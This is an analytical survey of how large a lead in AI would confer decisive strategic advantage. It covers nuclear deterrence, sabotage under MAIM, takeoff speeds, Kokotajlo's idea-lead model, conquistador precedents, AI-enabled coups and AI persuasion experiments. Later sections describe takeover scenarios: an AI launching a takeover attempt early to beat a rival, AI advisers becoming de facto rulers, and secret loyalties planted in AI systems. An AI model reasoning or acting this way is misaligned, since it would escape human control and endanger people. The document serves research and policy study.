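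Specialists disagree about whether destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal would be worth anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long taken a different view, *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that holds this view needs a smaller margin, so the required margin depends partly on how much damage a country's leaders would accept, which nobody can learn by measuring AI.

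A lead could still be useful below the nuclear threshold. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish a *strategic monopoly*, which would overturn the nuclear balance, from *subnuclear dominance*, which would let a state subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrent still worked. One of their examples of subnuclear dominance is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. But a nuclear power attacked this way might think its survival was at stake, and Winter-Levy expects nuclear threats to be credible in that situation. A state with subnuclear dominance over a nuclear power would therefore probably have to stop well short of conquering it.

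### The American monopoly

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to stop the Soviet programme. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb, so the American lead was long despite the leaks.

The American advantage outlasted the first Soviet nuclear test. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* dates the period in which the United States could have struck without massive retaliation from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first lacked the means to deliver its bombs. Eisenhower's objection to the death toll of a preventive war came later in this period, since he took office in 1953. Winter-Levy says earlier leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a pre-emptive strike and did not want to be the aggressor in another war.

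The US atomic monopoly shows that a country can lose a large lead in a single weapon without using that lead. It can't show whether a war would have succeeded, because nobody fought one. It is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because the United States had to choose between mass killing and restraint, while a leader in AI might have less destructive options.

### Could AI undermine retaliation?

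Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a lead in AI could let a state disarm a nuclear power, and that the main obstacle so far has been cost rather than physics. The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side spends to neutralise an additional weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's cost stayed the same, the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. More precise weapons might also reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection that restrained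 Eisenhower.

The numbers in this argument are not quite consistent. A tenfold saving would reduce a $10 million interceptor to $1 million, which only equals the price of the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of two space-launch companies. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of this, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because manufacturing also involves office work and the price of components largely reflects research and testing.

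The argument also depends on the follower's costs staying the same. A follower six or seven months behind, roughly where China stands on current measurements, would soon get similar savings, and the leader would have to build an enormous military system before then. This route therefore probably requires a lead of years, unless AI also makes construction much faster.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani are more sceptical. They accept that AI would help a state find and track its rival's weapons, but they expect the rival to respond. Many responses, such as building decoys or moving launchers more often, are cheap and need no advanced technology. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to trigger retaliation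 automatically. The attacker has to defeat all of these measures at the same time, because the defender needs only one of them to work.

The Cold War provides some evidence about what a technological lead can achieve. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was at times better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But according to Winter-Levy, it was never good enough at this to disarm the Soviet Union. This is evidence about human engineers, however, and a far more capable AI might find methods that neither side has thought of.

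Much of the disagreement is about speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage grows faster than those states can adapt, a dangerous period follows. Rivals would see a leader building huge missile defences and could respond, but they might not notice that it had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. A hidden improvement like this therefore needs a smaller lead than a visible construction programme. Even so, Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a new capability than AI developers take to invent it.

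### Striking before the lead is decisive

A follower that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. Hendrycks and his co-authors base a theory of deterrence, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), on this incentive. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Rivals would fear that the state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They argue that because sabotage is relatively easy, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

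If they are right, a leader has to protect its project against an opponent that only has to do enough damage to delay it, without winning a war. The paper criticises proposals for an American Manhattan Project on these grounds. Satellites could easily observe a huge computing facility in the desert, and China would not wait for it to succeed. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends clear communication about which acts would provoke which responses, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what happens inside them.

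Their precedents only partly support the theory. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, but the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities did, and Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute it to the United States and Israel. In all three cases the target was the weaker side, whereas MAIM requires a follower to attack a leader that may be able to hit back harder.

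Sabotage is also hard to time. Pimpale thinks it can work only early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that matters. But early on, the follower has the least evidence that the project will succeed and become dangerous, and Pimpale expects a physical attack on data centres or researchers to start a war. Covert sabotage is less risky, but it may delay the leader by only weeks or months.

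Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same incentive to argue against racing at all. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited war to stop it. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which states that were behind regularly went to war. A war game shows what its players find plausible, which is some evidence of how officials might reason but not of how often they would go to war.

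Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all three. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might hide its progress, but a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win the race themselves, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage is a further problem for the leader, because its lead disappears if rivals can steal its work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

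In replying to the first possibility, they assume that fear of a rival is the only motive for racing. A government might also race for the economic benefits or to dominate. The third possibility may be more likely than they suggest. With China about half a year behind, its leaders could reasonably prefer to catch up rather than start a war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

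| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the state, 2 for the rival |
| **State races** | 2 for the state, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10q if it holds back and 1 + q if it races. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, so a state needs very little trust in its rival. But this result depends on the low payoff of 2 for racing alone, which reflects the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a dictatorship at home. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believed its lead was already large and its AI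 controllable might well value racing alone that highly.

Supporters of MAIM and of a treaty also disagree about whether states could verify restraint. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, a condition under which verification has worked in the past. Pimpale objects that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the follower. Katzke and Futerman think the leader would benefit too, because winning the race would still expose it to war and to an AI it might not be able to control.

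## Is a shorter lead enough when technology advances faster?

If AI produced decades of progress in a few years, a lead of months might be enough for dominance. But the leader would have to stay months ahead while everyone sped up, which would be difficult.

### Takeoff and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how long takeoff lasts with the lag between the leading project and the next one. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lag is months, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get overwhelmingly ahead.

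To estimate the lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed over. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Spies and published information often helped the follower. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time and very likely to go through a slow one at the same time. If the takeoff is of intermediate length, the two might or might not overlap.

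There are only six cases, and an average would describe none of them, since three of the lags are four months or less and the other three are at least three years. All six cases also involve hardware that a country has to build and test, and Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. The lag was several years, but the academics didn't know they were in a race.

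Today's leads in AI are near the short end of this range. The top American companies are usually only weeks apart, so the second company would miss takeoff only if it were over within weeks.

Even a longer takeoff could produce a single winner if it started slowly and ended fast. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the *crossover*, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project that starts six months before its rival reaches superintelligence in month 12. The rival reaches the crossover only in month 15, so the leader has three months to disable the rival before the rival's fast stage begins.

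This example depends on the rival following the same timetable six months later. Bostrom thinks a lag could persist even if the follower watched the leader closely, because switching to a better method may take many months. A participant in Grace's online discussion asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't run it at once. Another answered that the rival might take a while to realise that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Both delays are plausible, but AI that was good at engineering could shorten them.

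### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano doubts that one project would suddenly leave the rest behind. He took over this side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano made his case in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. Christiano expects the whole takeoff to last a few years, which is slow only compared with one that lasts days or weeks.

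He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that brings almost as much economic growth and military power. Whoever builds the extremely capable system will therefore face rivals that have the slightly worse one. Hanson, whom Grace quotes, never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices in his nine years as an AI researcher. Getting many details right mattered more. His experience predates modern deep learning, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

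Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, replied to Christiano in 2021 that a system can have 95% of the ideas behind a breakthrough without even 10% of its effect. He pointed out that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go-playing ability, and that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful.

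AI progress so far fits Christiano's view better, since the top score on the Epoch index has risen fairly steadily. But that doesn't rule out a jump at a level of capability nobody has reached.

### From thirty years to a few months

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepts gradual progress for the sake of argument and tries to show that a single project could dominate anyway. Christiano had told people that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo's argument from there has four steps:

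1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common in technology.
4. The leading AI project could keep such a lead for several years.

He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would become able to take over the world in such a future.

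Kokotajlo argues that a leading project could extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, in reply to the common objection that no single project could innovate that fast. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, and the leading project finds 10 more and its nearest rival 8, which each keeps secret. The leader has produced less than a tenth of the total, but it can use 110 new ideas a year, while its rival can use 108 and everyone else 100, so its advantage grows every year.

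A project that keeps its ideas to itself has to prevent leaks and survive without selling everything it invents. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks one AI project would leak much less than an entire economy. He also noted that DeepMind's parent company kept funding it while it lost about a billion dollars a year.

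His illustration contains an arithmetic error. He imagines a leader whose one-year lead shrinks to six months because of leaks and sales, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead, about what the United States now has over China, equals 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress is at least 60 times faster. For a seven-week lead between two companies to equal 30 years, progress would have to be more than 200 times faster.

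### Would thirty years have been enough?

No country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so the first step depends on judging what would have happened if one had been. Kokotajlo points out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when a single iron-hulled steamship could have defeated a whole fleet of the older type. Aircraft facing others built 30 years earlier would be limited only by their ammunition. He also thinks any great power of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way. This is good evidence that a generation of progress wins battles, but conquering the world also takes supplies, occupying troops and time.

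Supplies are the weak point of Kokotajlo's comparison between the Germany of 1939 and the world of 1910. One reader objected that Germany depended on foreign trade that didn't exist in 1910. The reader also argued that Germany lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to conquer western Europe, and that the industry it captured there could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the quality it needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized western Europe before its economy collapsed, or else reorganised its economy within a year or two, but then conceded that the reader might be right.

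The objection is weaker for a country that gets 30 years ahead in the ordinary way, because its suppliers will have developed along with it. But it will still depend on them, and foreign suppliers could cut it off. An AI leader that bought its chips abroad would have the same weakness.

The same reader suggested the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as a real example of a gap close to 30 years, since most of the serious weapons in the country dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States overthrew the government within months but eventually suffered a political defeat.

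The lead a country or project needs must also depend on its size. A state with a fifth of the world economy would have to double in size only twice to match everyone else's current output, whereas a project with a budget of a billion dollars a year would have to double its budget about 17 times to match the size of the world economy. Kokotajlo guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. Even the guess about 1920 seems generous, since Estonia has only 1.3 million people and little arms industry.

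The second step, in which the required lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, has less support. Kokotajlo's evidence is that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for much of human history but was enough once industrialisation began. That suggests the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up, but doesn't show by how much. Research could also speed up while construction doesn't. If ideas came 100 times faster, a leader 0.3 years ahead would have 30 years' worth of extra ideas, but less than four months to turn them into weapons.

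### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because of a mistake in the fourth step, which he thinks none of his critics had noticed. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas (the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks) with a lead in clock time (how long the follower will take to have as many ideas as the leader has now).

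Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 30 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead.

The lead required for dominance is shorter when technology advances faster, but it is no easier to gain because it contains just as many ideas. At 30 ideas a year, the required lead of 30 years is 900 ideas. When progress is ten times faster, the required lead is 3 years, which at 300 ideas a year is still 900 ideas.

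| | Original speed | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains per year | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Time lead from 90 hoarded ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.03 years |
| Required time lead | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Required lead in ideas | 900 | 900 | 900 |

At every speed, the leader has a tenth of the ideas it needs. To stay three years ahead while progress speeds up tenfold, it would have to increase its hoard from 90 ideas to 900. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, this is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the twentieth century.

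He compares two projects that make all their discoveries themselves and keep them secret to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway's on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. At 10 metres per second the cars are 30 metres apart. At 30 metres per second they are 90 metres apart, but the second car is still three seconds behind. In the same way, the leading project's hoard of discoveries grows as both projects speed up while its time lead stays the same, so the original argument works in this case.

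But suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which the follower can also use. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

### How much of the progress is the leader's own

Kokotajlo doesn't give a formula for how much the lead shrinks, but one follows from his assumption that a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Let s be the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps secret, and suppose the follower would do equally well with the same ideas. By the time progress is k times faster, the two leads are approximately

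lead in ideas = starting lead in ideas × k^s

lead in time = starting lead in time × k^(s − 1)

For a leader that starts with 90 ideas, or three years, and needs 900 ideas, the results are:

| Share discovered in-house and kept | Lead at 10 times the speed | Lead at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 ideas, 4.5 months | 143 ideas, 17 days |
| 30% | 180 ideas, 7 months | 358 ideas, 6 weeks |
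| 50% | 285 ideas, 11 months | 900 ideas, 3.6 months |
| 100% | 900 ideas, 3 years | 9,000 ideas, 3 years |

Faster progress helps the leader little unless the leader produces much of that progress itself. If it produces 10%, even a hundredfold speed-up leaves it with less than a sixth of the ideas it needs, while the same speed-up is just enough if it produces 50%.

This is a problem for Bostrom's year-long takeoff. Grace observed that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. If so, the leader's six-month lead would shrink during the first nine months, and little of it might remain when the fast stage began.

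A similar problem arises if AI progresses gradually to slightly below human level and then takes off suddenly, a possibility that Issawiki's informal notes, *Soft-hard takeoff*, discuss. The leader would enter the sudden stage with whatever lead remained from the gradual one. If that lead was 17 days, the leader would finish the sudden stage before its rival started only if the stage took less than 17 days. The notes include a guess that Christiano would expect no winner even then, because the runners-up would have almost equally capable AI and could resist long enough to catch up.

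The model is crude, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. He would prefer one that based the ability to dominate directly on the lead in ideas, and he wants data on whether the lead required, in years, has fallen as ideas have come faster. The fixed requirement of 900 ideas is doubtful too, because it treats every idea as equally valuable. An extra 900 ideas might be overwhelming against a rival with 1,000 and barely noticeable against a rival with 100,000. If dominance depends on the ratio of the leader's ideas to the rival's, a general speed-up would hurt a leader that relied on public research.

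### Companies, states and secrets

Kokotajlo still thinks the historical premise is right and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. But his overall argument now supports nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely research is spread, the more a general speed-up works against a decisive lead.

He makes an exception for a takeoff concentrated in one place. He thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. But by the formula, a company with a 30% share and a three-year lead at the start would have only 40% of the ideas it needed after a hundredfold speed-up, if all other research were public. It would do better if its rivals also kept their research secret, because its own work would then make up more of the research it could use. Suppose the company and its nearest rival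 each did 30% of the world's research in secret and the remaining 40% was public. The company's share of its own progress would be 30/70, or 43%, and its lead would reach about 650 ideas, which is still too few.

Kokotajlo's estimate is more plausible if the company's share rises during takeoff. His review lists several ways this could happen. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, it may get more data from having more users, and a large company can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

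A major state is better placed than a company, because it can draw on a large part of the world's research and restrict what leaves the country. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He is sceptical about companies mainly because of size. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he would call that a coalition of states rather than a project.

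Christiano also argued that a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so falls behind in computing power. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected investors to cover the losses. He later accepted that in an economy growing very fast, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. A government can avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project. A company can also sell the use of its AI while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine, so hoarding may cost less than Christiano suggests.

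Faster progress could favour the leader if secrets lasted as long as they do now. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would become only slightly more frequent, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects events to move much faster than human institutions can comfortably handle. If a secret lasts two years on average, a project that discovers 30 ideas a year has about 60 secrets at any time, and one that discovers 300 a year has about 600. But if AI also made spying ten times faster, secrets would last about ten weeks and the second project would have only about 60.

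Rivals can also discover the same ideas themselves, and would do so sooner as their own research sped up. Kokotajlo accepts that slow leaks would help the leader but isn't sure they would outweigh the automatic shrinking of its time lead. He still thinks a decisive lead is probably more likely with AI than it was in earlier technological revolutions.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but he also treats secrecy as essential. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American AI laboratories drastically improve their security.

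Kokotajlo says he is somewhat confused about how his corrected model fits with history, in which he sees many rapid takeovers and a growing concentration of power. Part of the answer may be that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over by capturing the American government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, not by defeating it in a war. Taking over this way would not require a 30-year lead.

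## Can an actor take control without being the strongest?

An actor that captures an existing source of power doesn't have to build one of equal size. Someone who gains command of an army, for example, doesn't need the means to defeat it. If AI made such captures easier, the lead required for dominance could be much smaller than estimates based on winning wars.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) concludes that the level of advantage needed for dominance is hard to anticipate or even to measure. The report summarizes a project that mapped the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and built a software model into which users can enter their own probabilities.

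History gives some reason to think that the lead needed to take control might be small. Hitler gained control of Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, not by getting rich enough to own half its economy. Napoleon built his Grande Armée while he was conquering Europe, not before he started. Investors have also used borrowed money to take over companies. A buyer with $2 billion might gain control of a $10 billion company by borrowing the other $8 billion against the company's own assets.

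These people started with more advantages than the comparison suggests. Hitler's party won a third of the vote in the last free election before he became chancellor, Napoleon took over one of the strongest states in Europe, and the buyer of a company relies on courts to enforce the purchase. Hitler and Napoleon also lost to coalitions when they tried to dominate a continent. Their careers suggest that someone only slightly stronger than their rivals can capture a state, but that the state must still be strong enough to beat the others. The MTAIR researchers accept that the analogies might fail and that an AI project might need a large share of the world's resources, which they cap at half of world output.

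### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for closer precedents. He was arguing against the view that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he came back in 1521 leading a general uprising and won.

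Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He claimed to come in peace, so the emperor let him approach. Pizarro ambushed the emperor, gave orders through him for months, then killed him and took the capital with the help of some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, although his enemies had more cannons in several battles.

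Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. An AI might get a similar advantage from intelligence instead of experience. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

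The cases are less surprising once you count the allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been about equal in size. Cortés won by taking charge of a large force that already had reasons to fight, because many of the Aztecs' neighbours resented their rule. His victory is therefore a good precedent for capture only where the society is already divided.

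Readers also objected that the conquests owed much to disease. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled their capital, and that it killed his allies too. The objection is stronger for Peru, where an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped start the civil war. Even if disease had killed 90% of an empire's people, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. But a state that has lost most of its people and leaders may be unable to raise an army, so its strength could fall by far more than its population. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, although he had more support from home and wanted only ports, not whole empires.

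Kokotajlo chose three famous successes, which may not be typical. He answers that they came from one small region within a few decades, and that the conquistadors had few comparable failures. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion. The cases are good evidence that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society that is divided and misjudges the newcomers. They don't show how often this would work against governments that expected an attempt. One reader asked why small organisations don't take over weak countries today, and suggested that a leading state might punish them. An AI or a company would face the same threat unless it took control of the leading state.

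### Causing a catastrophe without ruling

An AI can be dangerous without being better than people at everything. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala asks which skills it would need, and how good it would have to be at them compared with humans. If attack is easier than defence in some field, such as biological warfare, a fairly small edge in that field might be enough.

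An AI that relied on power stations run by people would harm itself by killing those people, so to take over it would have to be able to rebuild as well as destroy. Sotala adds that the AI's goals affect the required margin. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might accept any number of deaths, whereas one that valued the happiness of living people would need gentler and probably more sophisticated methods. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, pointed out that automation will reduce AI's dependence on people over time. The required margin could therefore fall even if AI became no more capable.

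A *major strategic advantage*, Sotala's term for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, doesn't require the ability to rebuild or govern. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. How capable an AI must be to pose such a risk depends on society's defences. For example, biological skill that would be catastrophic where disease surveillance is poor might do limited damage where society can detect outbreaks and produce vaccines quickly. It also depends on what people have put the AI in charge of, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could cause a catastrophe with ordinary human intelligence.

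Competition between AIs could lead one to act before it was likely to succeed. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but a rival has an 80% chance of acting first and shutting it out. Waiting would leave it with a 12% chance (20% of 60%), so it does better to try now. Sotala also notes that such an AI might only be trying to protect itself from stronger systems, not to rule.

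AI developers may also give their systems autonomy voluntarily, to keep up with competitors or because they trust the AI or think it deserves freedom. Even an AI that officially only gives advice could end up in control. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so no employee will risk a job by disagreeing with it. It also describes a society in which employers automate one task after another because machines are cheaper, until AI runs much of the economy. This doesn't require a sudden leap in any AI's ability, and each step can be profitable for the people who take it.

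### Taking over a state from within

A coup normally requires many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government working. Their power to refuse protects the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

People plotting a coup might gain more from replacing the people they need with obedient AI systems than from acquiring better weapons. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and officials, each with a 90% chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is only 12%. If AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five agree is 59%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real decisions aren't independent: people tend to join the side they expect to win.

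Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways an actor could take control without being the strongest. A head of government could fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later adopts. A few people at a leading company could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

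In a coup, the relevant lead is the plotters' lead over the rest of the state, including the courts, the legislature and the security services. Comparisons of American and Chinese models don't measure this. If a company keeps its best model internal for several months, its insiders have a lead of several months over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Plotters might need no lead at all if the government's own AI systems were secretly loyal to them.

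The most useful checks make plotters depend on more people or systems that could refuse to help. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make AI systems refuse to assist a coup, whoever gives the order, and to let outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties. They also favour giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. A government could keep people in key military posts and buy its AI from more than one company, so that one compromised developer couldn't control everything. These measures take time and money, and a government that feared falling behind a foreign rival might skip them.

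The plotters would also risk losing power to their own AI. They would have to trust it with the state's weapons and administration, which would give it most of what it needed to take over if it had aims of its own.

### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion is the part of political capture that researchers have tested most directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

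The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. These are the average changes in attitude relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
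| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed attitudes more, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

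A follower half a year behind can also produce long messages almost instantly, so the leader may have a large advantage in persuasion over people without AI but little over a rival with slightly worse AI. This is a guess, because the experiments compared AI with humans, and no participant heard from two competing AIs.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

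When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

These results are a long way from control of a state. A two-point change in attitude may not change votes by as much, and a campaign's opponents would be talking to the same voters. Most voters have not volunteered for such a conversation, and many would ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since paying ten million people to chat for 14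 minutes at the £12 an hour that participants received would cost about £28 million.

Winning an election also wouldn't give an actor permanent control, because courts, officials and soldiers can still refuse unlawful orders. Someone planning a coup would need to persuade a few of these people to risk prison or death, which is very different from persuading someone to give up part of a £1 bonus. An AI that worked closely with a general for months might have more influence than a stranger in a short chat, but these experiments didn't test that.

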